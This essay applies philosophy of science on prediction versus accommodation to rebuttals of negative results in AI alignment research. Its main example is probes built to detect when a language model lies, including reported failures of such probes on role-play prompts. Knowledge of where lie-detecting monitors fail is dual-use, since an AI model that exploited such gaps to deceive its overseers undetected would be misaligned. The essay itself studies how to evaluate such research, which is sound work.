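# Prediction and accommodation: how much credit a rebuttal of a negative result in AI alignment deserves

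## Negative results, rebuttals, and two ways of fitting the facts

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. A negative result in alignment is a finding that counts against one of the field's methods or claims. For instance, a method may perform worse than a much simpler baseline, or stop working on data slightly different from the data its inventors used. Defenders usually respond with a rebuttal, which is an argument or experiment meant to show that the negative result is less damaging than it seems. Some defenders only explain the damaging result, while others also predict results that nobody has yet seen. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s over whether a hypothesis deserves extra credit for such predictions.

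A recent negative result comes from lie detection. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, to detect a property such as whether the model is lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the harder version of the test, they placed a true answer and a false one after the same instruction to play the character, and measured how well each probe told them apart. On their scale, 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe mistakes every true answer for a false one and vice versa. One probe, which reads the model's activations as it replies to the question "Did you lie?", scored 0.90 on the easier version with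 Meta's Llama 3.3 70B but 0.33 on the harder one.

### Why a failed test seldom settles the matter

The score of 0.33 does not by itself refute the core claim behind lie-detecting probes, which is the claim a defender wants to keep. That claim is roughly that models carry an internal signal of what they represent as true and that a simple classifier can find it. It implies a score on a particular data set only when combined with auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions needed to derive a testable result.

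The test relies on many such assumptions. One is that the training data taught the probe to detect truth rather than something correlated with truth. Another is that the researchers read from a suitable layer of the network. The layer is a free parameter, meaning a choice that the core claim leaves open and that data can settle. For two of the eight probes, the usual selection rule picked the very early layers 4 and 5, so von Klinski and colleagues used a different rule, more favorable to those probes, and got layers 22 and 36. The definition of a lie is also an assumption. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie when it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant. Someone who thinks that a model playing a character takes on the character's beliefs could reply that a probe that tracked those beliefs was working correctly.

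The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point early in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* sets out the logic. If the core claim and all the auxiliary hypotheses are true, we should observe a certain result. We do not observe it, so at least one of these is false. But "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed", as Duhem wrote in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

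Blaming an auxiliary hypothesis can therefore be legitimate. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's mechanics, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier blamed the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. There was no such planet, and Einstein later explained the orbit. The good reply couldn't be distinguished from the bad one by its form, but both gave astronomers a place to look.

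### One failure, and people who explain it

An invented case shows the difference between the two sorts of rebuttal. A team trains a lie-detecting probe on one-sentence answers. On test data kept out of training, the probe is right 95 percent of the time. Critics then try it on long customer-service replies, where it does no better than chance. Ruth, who helped build the probe, studies the failures and argues that they occur because the probe averages over every word, so the harmless words in a long reply dilute the signal. Omar gives the same explanation but also proposes a test, which nobody has run yet. He predicts that if each reply is cut down to the sentence that contains the claim, the same probe, without retraining, will be right at least 85 percent of the time. If its accuracy stays near 50 percent, the length of the replies did not cause the failures.

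Both of them fit the coin-like score, and both do so by accommodation: the fit between a hypothesis and a result that its author built it to fit. Prediction is the fit between a hypothesis and a result that its author did not use in building it, whether or not anyone already knew the result. A forecast is a prediction that someone states before the result is known, and only Omar has made one. (Philosophers once drew the line by date alone. Most now go by use, after a revision that Elie Zahar proposed in 1973, and call a result that the author did not use "use-novel".)

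If the critics run Omar's test and the probe gets 91 percent, Omar has two results supporting his hypothesis where Ruth had one. Even people who think the order of events is irrelevant can agree that two results are more evidence than one. The contested question is whether it also matters that Omar predicted the second result. In a version of the story without Omar, someone happens to publish the 91 percent, and only then does Lena propose the length explanation, which she built to cover both scores. Her hypothesis is word for word the same as Omar's, and the two results are the same. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more when predicted than when accommodated, so a predictivist gives Omar's version more credit than Lena's. It sounds odd that a claim about probes could be better supported because of when somebody thought of it.

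The opposite answer also has a problem. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly collects data, fits a theory to them, and then publicly announces that the theory predicts exactly such data. We would call this dishonest. But if the order makes no difference to how well the data support the theory, the scientist has lied only about an incidental detail.

Real rebuttals and repairs often mix prediction and accommodation. After finding the role-play failures, von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the old probes were detecting things that accompany truth in their training data: how likely an answer is, whether it agrees with the character's beliefs, and whether it obeys instructions. For each of these, they built a test in which it no longer coincides with truth. They also trained a new probe partly on examples where the obedient answer is false. It scored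 perfectly on all three tests, but this is weak evidence because they had designed its training data to produce that result. Its score of 0.976 on the harder role-play test is stronger evidence because its training data contained no such characters, although they knew about the role-play failures when they designed it. Their explanation also implied that a probe that passed all three tests should cope with role-play. On a newer model, Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on role-play. They conclude that other confusions probably remain to be found.

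### The older dispute

The debate began over the "method of hypothesis", the practice of supposing unobservable things to explain observable ones. Critics objected that one can always adjust such a hypothesis to fit whatever is observed. William Whewell and John Herschel answered that some hypotheses also predict phenomena nobody has seen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Whewell even held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill disagreed, writing in 1843 that fulfilled predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that it is strange for scientific thinkers to lay much stress on them.

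Whewell claimed too much, because a false theory can predict well. Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune, even though it is strictly speaking false. Mill's scornful view is also incomplete, since it doesn't explain why the secretive scientist's lie bothers us.

In the twentieth century, Karl Popper argued that a confirmation should count only if it results from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail had we not known the theory. He was struck that the followers of Marx and Freud could explain anything that happened, whereas Einstein's relativity had made claims that could have turned out false. Omar's 85 percent is risky in this sense because the critics expected something near 50. "Somewhat better than before" would have risked very little. In terms of probability, the two predictions differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result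 is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Popper would not have put it that way, because he denied that any evidence makes a theory probable.

Popper also called a hypothesis ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain one particular difficulty and nobody can test it independently. Ruth's explanation is not ad hoc by this standard. She named no test, but her explanation implies one that a critic could work out. A defender who said only that customer-service replies are "unrepresentative" would be giving an ad hoc explanation.

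Imre Lakatos thought that Popper had made refutation too easy. Scientists keep theories that have failed tests, and often they are right to. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) therefore judged whole series of theories. The theories in a series share a "hard core", which their defenders protect by changing the auxiliary hypotheses around it. Defenders may make any changes they like, as long as each new version adds new predictions and some of those predictions come true. Lakatos called a series progressive if it meets this condition and degenerating if it does not.

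His illustration was an imaginary planet that deviates slightly from its predicted path. The Newtonian supposes that an unseen small planet is nearby and asks for a bigger telescope. The telescope finds nothing, so the Newtonian supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet and sends a satellite to detect it. The satellite finds nothing either, so the Newtonian suggests that its instruments may be to blame. Lakatos approved of these rescues because each brought a new test, provided that there was a success at least intermittently. He did not say how often. This seems to be a weakness in the rule, because a defender of a failing alignment method could go on naming tests for years, fail most of them, and still point to the occasional success.

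### Kinds of predictivism

Later philosophers split predictivism in two ways. Global predictivism holds that prediction is always better than accommodation, while local predictivism holds that it is better only in some cases. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself, while weak predictivism holds that prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a simpler hypothesis or a more reliable way of arriving at hypotheses. The philosopher Roger White has called the weak version uncontroversial, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some who argue against predictivism allow that a weak form may be true.

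The choice between the strong and weak views matters in practice. If the weak view is correct, a reader who could inspect the underlying virtue directly would not need the history. Someone who could see that the length explanation is simple and well supported could ignore whether it came from Omar or Lena. Readers of rebuttals can seldom do this, because they see only the explanation the author settled on, not the four the author may have tried first. Douglas and Magnus argue that real scientists never have perfect knowledge of their theories and evidence, so prediction remains useful as a sign of the underlying virtue. They also think that prediction indicates several virtues at once, which neither the strong view nor the usual weak one allows. They report that predictivists now largely agree that accommodated evidence gives some support, but still dispute how much less it gives than predicted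 evidence, and why.

### What the credit is for

People who argue about a rebuttal often have different questions in mind: whether the method works, whether this explanation of the failure is right, or whether anybody should keep funding the research. Omar's success supports a different answer to each.

The result strongly supports his explanation, but its implications for the method are mixed. The probe can handle a single sentence taken from a long reply, but it is now more certain that the probe cannot handle the whole reply, so a company should not use it to monitor long conversations. A good rebuttal can thus confirm the failure it explains. The failure of one probe is also weak evidence about probes in general, since Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got newly trained probes to work in a setting where earlier ones had not.

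Lakatos was lenient about funding. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that new programmes may need decades before they produce anything, and that it is not dishonest to stick to a degenerating one and try to turn it round, as long as its defenders keep the record public. By that standard even Ruth, who has forecast nothing, may reasonably ask for another year. But a funder with a fixed budget has to compare her with other applicants, and Lakatos also held that a theory falls only to a better theory. When an alignment method loses to a simple baseline, the negative result also supplies the rival.

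Several kinds of evidence are relevant to how much more credit Omar deserves than Lena, and on which of these questions. Analysis of how theories are built comes first, because it bears on whether a rebuttal's author needed the damaging result at all. Arguments about how people behave when they know the answer they have to reach come next, along with a statistical argument about overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of one data set so closely that accuracy on new data falls. Probability theory follows, with arguments on both sides. John Maynard Keynes denied that the order of theory and evidence adds anything, while others treat a successful forecast as evidence about the forecaster. The record of science is next, and then experiments in alignment. The most detailed alignment case is a dispute over how well sparse autoencoders work for steering. Sparse autoencoders are small networks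 that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many, and steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. Public forecasts by alignment researchers come last.

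## Use-novelty: was the damaging result needed to build the rebuttal?

Mercury's orbit did much to persuade philosophers that a result can support a theory even if it was known before the theory was proposed. The planet's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, shifts a little on each circuit, and it shifts faster than astronomers could explain with Newton's mechanics. They had known this for decades when Einstein published general relativity, which gives the right figure. It is hard to believe that this match counts for nothing just because the shift was already known, since Einstein's equations could have given the wrong figure.

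Elie Zahar, who worked in Lakatos's framework, therefore changed the definition in 1973. He defined a novel fact as one outside the "problem-situation" that guided the theorist in building the hypothesis (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His example was Mercury's orbit, which he held Einstein had not used to build general relativity. Michael Gardner noted in 1982 that the definition and the example do not quite match. A theorist may hope to explain a fact, which makes it part of the problem, without using it to build the theory. Later writers mostly defined novelty by whether the theorist had used the fact.

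The change also matters for rebuttals. In the invented case of the lie-detecting probe, suppose that a researcher called Ines has read about the near-chance score on long replies but not the paper reporting 91 percent on shortened ones. She arrives at the length explanation by herself. The field already knew about the 91 percent, but it tests her explanation as fairly as it tested Omar's. But as Douglas and Magnus point out, outsiders can check a date more easily than what a researcher used to build an explanation. Scholars have disputed Zahar's account even in the case of Mercury.

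### Three ways for a rescue to be ad hoc

Zahar also distinguished three complaints that people confuse when they call a hypothesis ad hoc. Some invented replies to the probe's failure on long texts show how the complaints differ.

One complaint, from Popper, is that nobody can test the new hypothesis independently. This applies to a defender who merely calls the critics' replies "unrepresentative". Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, gives the example of an alleged psychic who fails to "see" a drawing in a sealed envelope and then explains that the gift does not work while skeptical scientists are watching.

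A hypothesis can also be ad hoc because none of its new predictions has been confirmed, either because they failed or nobody has tested them. Omar's explanation is ad hoc in this sense for now, because the critics haven't run his test. Calling a recent rebuttal ad hoc may therefore mean only that its predictions haven't been tested yet, which is not a criticism of the person who wrote it.

Zahar's remaining complaint is about changes to the auxiliary hypotheses that go against the spirit of the programme, meaning its own guidance on how to develop its theories. Suppose a defender adds a component that looks up each claim in an encyclopedia and overrules the probe when they disagree. The combined system gets 90 percent on the long replies and then does equally well on legal letters, so the rescue has new consequences that have come true. But the core claim was that models carry an internal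 signal of what they represent as true, and the encyclopedia would work just as well if they had no such signal. The system would therefore satisfy someone who only wanted a lie detector, but its success is almost no evidence about whether the core claim is right.

### What a fitted result supports

The philosopher John Worrall gives the fullest account of why it should matter whether a result was used to build a theory. *Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) starts from Duhem's point that a core claim has no testable consequences by itself. Scientists are right to use data to set the claim's free parameters, because it would be mad to guess one value after another and test each.

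His standard example is the wave theory of light as physicists held it in the nineteenth century. Its core claim was that light consists of waves in an elastic medium. This does not fix the wavelength of the light from any particular source, such as a sodium lamp. To find it, a physicist shines the lamp through two narrow slits onto a screen, where a pattern of bright and dark fringes appears. The wave theory implies, with a couple of idealizations, that

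λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the slits, D is the distance from the slits to the screen, and X is the distance from the central fringe to the next one. Everything on the right can be measured with a ruler or something like it. With slits 0.2 millimeters apart, a screen 1 meter away and a first fringe 2.95 millimeters from the center, the wavelength comes out at about 590 nanometers, or billionths of a meter.

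The physicist now has a more specific theory: light is a wave, and sodium light has a wavelength of 590 nanometers. For anyone who already accepts the wave theory, the measured spacing is conclusive evidence for this version, apart from measurement error. For someone who thinks that light consists of particles, the spacing is no reason to change sides, because the wave theorist would have turned any other spacing into some other wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional support. The data support the specific version only to the extent that there is independent reason to accept the core. (The verdict concerns the spacing. That there are fringes at all is a separate fact, which the idea of waves explains without any measured number.)

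The condition matters because bad rescues follow the same steps. Some creationists hold that God made the universe in 4004 BC, and fossils look like strong evidence against this. One reply, which goes back to Gosse, is that God made the rocks with the fossils already inside. Given the core claim, the fossil record does show which universe God chose to create, but it gives no reason to accept the core claim itself. Worrall finds no logical difference between this and the sodium lamp case. The difference is that physicists had other evidence for the wave theory, while creationists have none for their core claim.

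Once the physicist has fixed the wavelength, they can test the theory by shining the same lamp through one slit instead of two. If that slit is 0.1 millimeters wide and the screen is again 1 meter away, the first dark band should fall about 5.9 millimeters from the center. The physicist can no longer adjust the wavelength to suit the outcome, so a band at 5.9 millimeters supports the core claim as well as the specific version. Worrall calls this unconditional support. The order of the experiments doesn't matter, because one result is needed to fix the wavelength and the other then supports the core claim. Worrall would give two points to an imaginary theory that implied both results without fitting either, one to the wave theory, and none to a particle theory that had to fit both.

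Unconditional support can also come from a result that follows from the core with only natural assumptions. Mars generally drifts eastward against the stars, but it sometimes stops, moves backward for a while, and then resumes. Ptolemy's followers, who put the earth at the center, explained this by adding an epicycle, a smaller circle on which Mars turns as it travels round the larger one, and they chose its size and speed to fit the observed motion. Copernicus needed no epicycle for this, because if both planets circle the sun and the earth is on the faster, inner track, Mars must seem to move backward whenever the earth overtakes it. The backward motion had been known for centuries, yet Worrall counts it as a prediction of Copernicus's theory.

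Worrall points out that the epicycle for Mars had a further consequence, even though epicycles are the standard example of an ad hoc device. The epicycle puts Mars closest to the earth, and so brightest, during its backward motion. This is true, and for some planets people can roughly confirm it with the naked eye. As far as Worrall can tell, no follower of Ptolemy noticed this consequence. Before calling a rebuttal untestable, a critic should therefore try to derive consequences that its author missed.

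Worrall counts a leftover success in favor of the core because of the intuition that it would be a miracle if a theory did so well and were entirely off track. He admits that this isn't much of a justification. He concludes only that the theory is probably "along the right lines" and that scientists may have some confidence in extending its core to new areas. For an alignment method, that bears most directly on whether anybody should develop it further, and less on whether today's version is fit to use.

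### Does a fitted result ever support anything?

Some philosophers take a stricter view than Worrall and hold that a theory gets no support from evidence that its author built it to fit. If they were right, Ruth's explanation of the probe's failure would have no evidence to support it. Ronald Giere gave the usual argument in the 1980s, writing that facts used to build a hypothesis had "no chance of refuting the hypothesis even if it were wildly mistaken".

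Mayo lays out the steps of the argument. A good fit is a poor test of a hypothesis if the fit was highly probable even if the hypothesis is false. When a scientist builds a hypothesis to fit the data, the fit is certain, no matter what. The fit was therefore highly probable even if the hypothesis is false, so the data do not test it.

The mistake is to infer "even supposing that the hypothesis is false" from "no matter what". If "no matter what" means "no matter how the data turn out", the fit is certain. But the conclusion follows only if it means "no matter whether the hypothesis is true", and nothing in the argument shows that. A procedure can be sure to produce a hypothesis that fits the data and still seldom or never produce a false one.

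Mayo's simplest example is the average score of the students in a logic class on the SAT, an American college entrance test. If the average is 1121, the hypothesis that it is 1121 is bound to fit the scores, because it was calculated from them, but the scores are also perfect evidence for it. Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, used an urn containing black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone repeatedly draws a ticket and puts it back. If 300 of 1,000 draws are black, the obvious hypothesis is that 30 percent of the tickets are black, give or take three percentage points. The draws suggested this hypothesis, and they also support it well.

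By contrast, imagine a pollster whose method always concludes that at least half the country approves of the president. This method is also certain to reach its answer, but it does so even when the answer is false. Mayo thinks that this is what people rightly dislike about after-the-fact explanations. In Mayo's view, a hypothesis earns support by passing a severe test, which is one it would probably have failed if it were false. Novelty is often a sign of severity, but evidence that was already known can also provide a severe test. After the bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993, nineteen callers claimed responsibility within a day, all of them after the first news reports. Anybody could have made those calls, guilty or not. The investigators also worked backward from known evidence, but theirs included an identification number on a piece of a truck's chassis. The number led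 them to the man who had rented the van, and it was very unlikely to lead to the wrong van.

Worrall agrees that fitted data can support a hypothesis but objects to calling such cases tests. Adding up the scores demonstrates the class average, and the scores could not have refuted the figure calculated from them. More importantly, nobody doubts the framework in these examples, since averages are a matter of arithmetic and everyone assumes that the proportion of tickets in the urn stays the same from draw to draw. The wave theory of light, by contrast, was a conjecture that physicists later replaced, and the version with a wavelength of 590 nanometers would have fitted the two-slit fringes whether or not light was a wave.

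The examples do refute the claim that fitted evidence never gives support. They are less useful for defending an alignment method, because there the framework itself is usually in dispute. If critics doubt that probes find any signal of truth, a layer or threshold that the defender has fitted to the critics' data is like the wavelength of sodium light. It helps them choose a version of the method only if they already believe in the method.

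An explanation fitted to a failure can deserve more credit when the damaging data themselves show signs of the particular fault. During the solar eclipse of May 1919, British expeditions photographed stars near the sun to measure how far its gravity bent their light. Einstein's theory implied a deflection of 1.75 seconds of arc at the sun's edge, and Newton's implied 0.87. Two sets of photographs gave 1.98 and 1.61. A third set, from another telescope at Sobral in Brazil, gave a value close to Newton's. The astronomers discounted that set because, they said, the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror.

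The astronomers had built the distorted-mirror explanation from the unwelcome data, and it rescued the theory that those data threatened. Mayo nevertheless defends it. When the astronomers developed the first of these plates, the day after the eclipse, they recorded a serious change of focus and doubted whether they could get much from them. The star images also looked different from those on comparison plates. Even a slight change of focus can shift the images by as much as the effect that the astronomers were trying to measure. The blurring was thus evidence for the distorted mirror, independent of the unwelcome measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Hudson has argued that there were legitimate reasons at the time to doubt that those photographs were unreliable.

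Ruth could look for similar marks in the long replies. Suppose the probe's word-by-word readings jump at each false claim and stay flat through the greetings and apologies around it. We would expect that pattern if her explanation were right, and it would be surprising if the probe had failed for an unrelated reason, such as never having learned to detect lies about refunds. Ruth would then have good evidence for her explanation, even though she had forecast nothing and had used only the replies on which the probe failed.

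### Used or needed

Zahar's revision makes support depend on what a theorist used, so readers seem to need the theorist's private history to weigh the evidence. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions have no obvious bearing on how well supported the theory is. Alan Musgrave made the point with a puzzle about two scientists who reach the same theory, one using a certain result and one without it. It would be absurd if the result supported the theory for only one of them.

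Worrall replies that what counts is whether the theorist needed the result, which depends on the theory. The wave theory gives no reason for sodium light to have one wavelength rather than another, so any physicist using it needs a measurement. Even if a physicist correctly guessed 590 nanometers before anyone had measured it, the number would not follow from the theory. On Worrall's account, the two-slit fringes would therefore still give the wave theory no unconditional support. Conversely, a scientist may fit a quantity to data without noticing that the theory's core already gives a reason for its value. The data then still support the core in full.

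By this standard, the 91 percent supports the explanation equally in Omar's story and in Lena's. Lena used the 91 percent when she built her explanation, but she did not need it. Ruth and Omar had reached the length explanation from the coin-like score alone, and it gave reason to expect a recovery on shortened replies, because the probe did well on single sentences. The 91 percent would support Lena's explanation less if she had needed it to fill in a detail. She might claim, for example, that the probe copes with texts of up to forty words, having chosen forty because that was the length of the shortened replies. Worrall has since defended much the same view, and in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) he again denied that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

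This answers Leplin and Musgrave, but it relies on people being able to tell what a core claim gives them reason to expect. Worrall says that, at least in mature sciences, this is an objective matter that anyone can settle by studying the research programme. Even there it can be hard to settle, as Giere and Worrall both examined Fresnel's wave theory of diffraction and disagreed about whether a well-known pattern was used to build it. In *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Votsis regards Worrall's version of predictivism as the most sophisticated but still finds faults in it.

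Alignment research is far from being a mature science in this sense. The claim that models carry an internal signal of truth does not specify which layer to probe. A physicist can usually point to the equations to show that a result follows "naturally" from a core, as Worrall puts it, but a defender of probes who calls a choice of layer natural is often reporting a hunch. Readers may then have to go back to asking what the defender had seen when choosing the layer.

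### What to ask of a rebuttal

Suppose that a defender blames the probe's failure on the choice of layer, tries all eighty of the model's layers on the critics' long replies, and finds that a probe at layer 31 is right 88 percent of the time. Because the defender used the critics' own data to choose the layer, the result mainly supports a conditional claim, that if the model carries a readable signal of truth in long replies, layer 31 is a good place to look. It supports the core claim slightly more than the spacing of the fringes supported the wave theory, because all eighty layers might have failed, whereas a wavelength can take whatever value the measurement requires. How much more depends on how easily the best of eighty attempts could have reached 88 percent by luck.

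Now that the layer is fixed, further predictions follow from the rebuttal. If layer 31 is the right place, it should also work on long replies from a different company, and perhaps on legal letters. Success there would support the core claim even though the layer was chosen by fitting. Mayo (2014) applies the charge of double-counting only when the same data are used both to build a hypothesis and to support it, and excludes cases where the support comes from distinct data.

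The defender might instead choose a new layer for each new set of texts. The defender would then use every result to choose a layer, so none could support the core. The physicist Frederick Lindemann made this complaint in 1919 about Oliver Lodge, who wanted to save Newton's theory from the eclipse results by giving the ether, the supposed medium of light, special properties near the sun. The same law could also cover the shift in Mercury's orbit, but Lindemann pointed out that it needed a different constant for each effect. Lodge had promised this rescue before the results were in, but Mayo notes that this did not make it any more impressive.

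## Fudging: how knowing the answer can distort an explanation

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that an author who already knows a result may distort an explanation to fit it, and that readers often can't tell how much the author has done so. Readers therefore have a reason to ask whether the author knew the result beforehand.

Lipton made the argument in a book about how people reason from evidence to hypotheses. He held that we judge how likely a hypothesis is partly by how much understanding it would give us if it were true. He called the hypothesis that would give the most understanding the "loveliest", according to Lyons's (2006) review of the book, also titled *Inference to the Best Explanation*. A distorted explanation is less lovely, so by Lipton's standard we should also think it less likely.

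### How an explanation gets bent

A theorist whose favorite theory does not imply a known result can alter the theory until it does, or alter the auxiliary hypotheses that connect the theory to the result. Lipton called both "fudging", and he thought a theorist might do it without noticing. In Syrjänen's description of the argument in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (2022), altering the theory makes it less simple, and altering the auxiliary hypotheses makes the evidence less relevant to the theory. A theorist who does not know the result can't make either change in order to fit it.

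The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains fudging with the theory of phlogiston, which held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. They should therefore get lighter, but some get heavier. To save the theory, its defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, so that a substance gained weight by losing it. This accounted for the weight gain, but it clashed with the belief that no substance weighs less than nothing, and with the fact that many things do get lighter when they burn.

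A fudged defense of the lie-detecting probe might look less absurd. Say Ruth finds that dilution by harmless words accounts for most of the probe's failures, but not for the lies it misses in some short replies about refunds. She might add that models do not represent a company's refund policy as true or false, so the probe has nothing to detect there. Or she might keep her explanation and decide, after seeing the scores, that eleven of the short replies are too ambiguous to count. The first move complicates her explanation, and the second changes an auxiliary hypothesis about the test data. Either could be right, but she went looking for it because she needed it to defend the probe, and she would not have reread those eleven replies if the probe had got them right.

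Lipton distinguished the actual support that evidence gives a hypothesis from its assessed support, which is how strong somebody judges that support to be. Ruth may sincerely think that her remark about refund policies is a natural part of the explanation. Her colleagues may see more clearly that it isn't, but they can be wrong too, because the support for scientific theories is, in Lipton's words, "translucent, not transparent". Because assessed support doesn't always match actual support, it is useful to know how Ruth arrived at her explanation. If she was accommodating a result, that is some evidence that her explanation is worse than it looks.

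How much fudging matters depends on the hypothesis. Lipton thought it hardly matters for the hypothesis that all sparrows use a certain courtship song, because there is little in it to adjust. He thought it did matter that Einstein had predicted the shift in Mercury's orbit rather than accommodated it, because general relativity is so complex. Ruth's original claim, that harmless words dilute the signal, is closer to the sparrow hypothesis. A defense that depends on the choice of layer, the definition of a lie and the method of averaging can be adjusted in many more ways.

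According to Lyons, Lipton also argued that when a theory predicts some data, its truth can be the best explanation of the fit, but when it accommodates them, a rival explanation is that the author fudged. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, rejects a similar argument from Jarrett Leplin because a hypothesis can be built to fit the data and still be correct. That is a good reply if the complaint is only that the author was aiming at the result. Fudging is the narrower charge that the author could reach the result only by making the hypothesis worse, in which case the hypothesis is less likely to be true.

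### Does the history matter once readers can look?

Lena knew about the 91 percent, but her explanation was word for word the same as Omar's. If their auxiliary hypotheses are also the same, the two explanations contain the same amount of fudging, and the evidence actually supports them equally. Readers who know that Omar reached his explanation without the 91 percent have no reason to suspect that Lena adjusted hers to fit it. If they have only Lena's paper, they do have a reason, but only to the extent that they can't check for such adjustments themselves.

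Syrjänen thinks that other scientists can usually detect fudging. Lipton gave no example of fudging that fooled other scientists, and he admitted that he could not say precisely how to compare the amount of fudging in two theories. Researchers in management and psychology have complained about HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), which means presenting a hypothesis as if it had come before the data. Syrjänen quotes an editor, Shaw, who warned authors that HARKing leaves signs and gets papers rejected. The signs include measurements that don't match the theory they are supposed to test, and contorted theories. Rubin, a methodologist, wrote that peer reviewers notice such faults whether or not they suspect HARKing.

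This testimony deserves limited weight, because reviewers know only about the fudges they caught. They would be just as confident if they had missed as many as they caught. Still, the burden of proof seems to be on Lipton, since he asks readers to give an explanation less credit even after they have examined it and found nothing wrong.

Syrjänen also argues that fudged hypotheses do limited harm because they are narrow. Rubin's example is the claim that prejudice raises self-esteem only among black women aged fifty or more. Few people would build on that, whereas a simple, sweeping claim that came true by luck could mislead a whole field. This argument is less reassuring when the claim is about an alignment method. A company that wants to keep using a probe needs only a reason to think that the failure doesn't apply to its own product, and a narrow exception provides one.

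### What readers of a machine-learning paper can check

Full inspection is sometimes realistic. If Ruth publishes her code and data, and the probe runs on a model whose weights anyone can download, a skeptic can put the eleven ambiguous replies back and see whether her result holds. The skeptic can also try the other layers and run ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. If the probe's accuracy barely changes whichever way the skeptic makes these choices, it hardly matters how Ruth made them. Open reporting also helps. Von Klinski and colleagues disclosed their change to the rule for choosing layers, so readers can judge it.

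Other things are much harder to inspect. Code usually shows only the final procedure, authors choose which ablations to report, and discarded runs seldom appear. A reader who sees one tidy explanation can't tell whether it was Ruth's first or her twentieth, even by rerunning her code. Even a complete log of her experiments would leave out what she noticed while reading the failures. When a result depends on a company's private model, or on a training run that costs millions of dollars, most outsiders can't repeat the work. In these cases they have more reason to ask what the author knew and when.

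Syrjänen accepts that prediction has an advantage in one kind of case, when a model is so complex that nobody can see why it works. Climate models are the main example. Scientists represent some processes, such as those too small to model directly, with free parameters, which they tune until the model matches past records. The match may mean that the model represents the climate well, or that several errors cancel out by chance. If the model also matches data that nobody used for tuning, a chance cancellation is somewhat less likely. Syrjänen calls this advantage very modest, because it still doesn't reveal why the model works.

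A trained probe poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. Even if its author publishes every number in it, a reader can't tell from them whether the probe responds to truth or to something that correlated with truth in the training data. Results on new kinds of text are therefore valuable even when the author has hidden nothing. Ruth's explanation, by contrast, is a short claim in plain English, so readers can largely judge it by thinking about it.

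### The forecaster's own distortions

Syrjänen complains more broadly that philosophers have listed the vices of accommodators and overlooked those of forecasters. A researcher who has announced a hypothesis can cherry-pick, reporting whichever of several results supports it best. Someone without a hypothesis can hunt through the results for a hypothesis to adopt. Syrjänen compares the two practices for a true effect of 0.20, assuming that each is equally common and that researchers have ten results to choose from. They raise the average reported effect by almost the same amount, cherry-picking to 0.229 and hunting to 0.232.

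A field can also mislead its readers even when every researcher behaves well, if most of the hypotheses they test are false and journals prefer successes. Syrjänen cites an estimate that only 9 percent of the effects that social psychologists test for are real. At that rate, 90 of every 1,000 predictions they test are correct. If their experiments detect 80 percent of the real effects and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the false predictions, they get 72 real successes and about 46 false ones. If the failures go unpublished, nearly four in ten of the published successes are false.

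This calculation depends on failures being hidden, and it doesn't show that an accommodated hypothesis would have done better. Syrjänen says only that it might, depending on the quality of the accommodation. In one survey, social and personality psychologists said they seldom reported unexpected findings as expected. Some who had done so explained that they had repeated the study and got the same result, or that a more careful reading of the literature would have led them to the hypothesis anyway. Accommodation of that quality may well be more trustworthy than a surprising forecast that came true once. Omar can't hide a failed forecast if he announces it before the critics run the test.

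Dellsén goes further and argues that accommodation has an advantage. A scientist who has made a prediction wants the data to agree with it, and may invent or distort data to get that result. Scientists who have no hypothesis yet can't distort the data to fit one, and have no need to, since they can choose a hypothesis that fits the data. Francis Bacon had a similar worry some four hundred years ago. Lipton (1998) reports in *Cambridge Contributions* that Bacon advised scientists to observe before they form a hypothesis, in case attachment to it biases what they observe.

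The distortion can be unintentional. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than forty French scientists said they had seen the effect too, though N-rays do not exist. Deliberate fraud also happens. In surveys that Dellsén cites, about 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14 percent said they knew of colleagues who had.

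To work out what these doubts do to a hypothesis, Dellsén uses a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that is itself uncertain. If H is the hypothesis and D is the claim that the reported data are accurate, then

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D)

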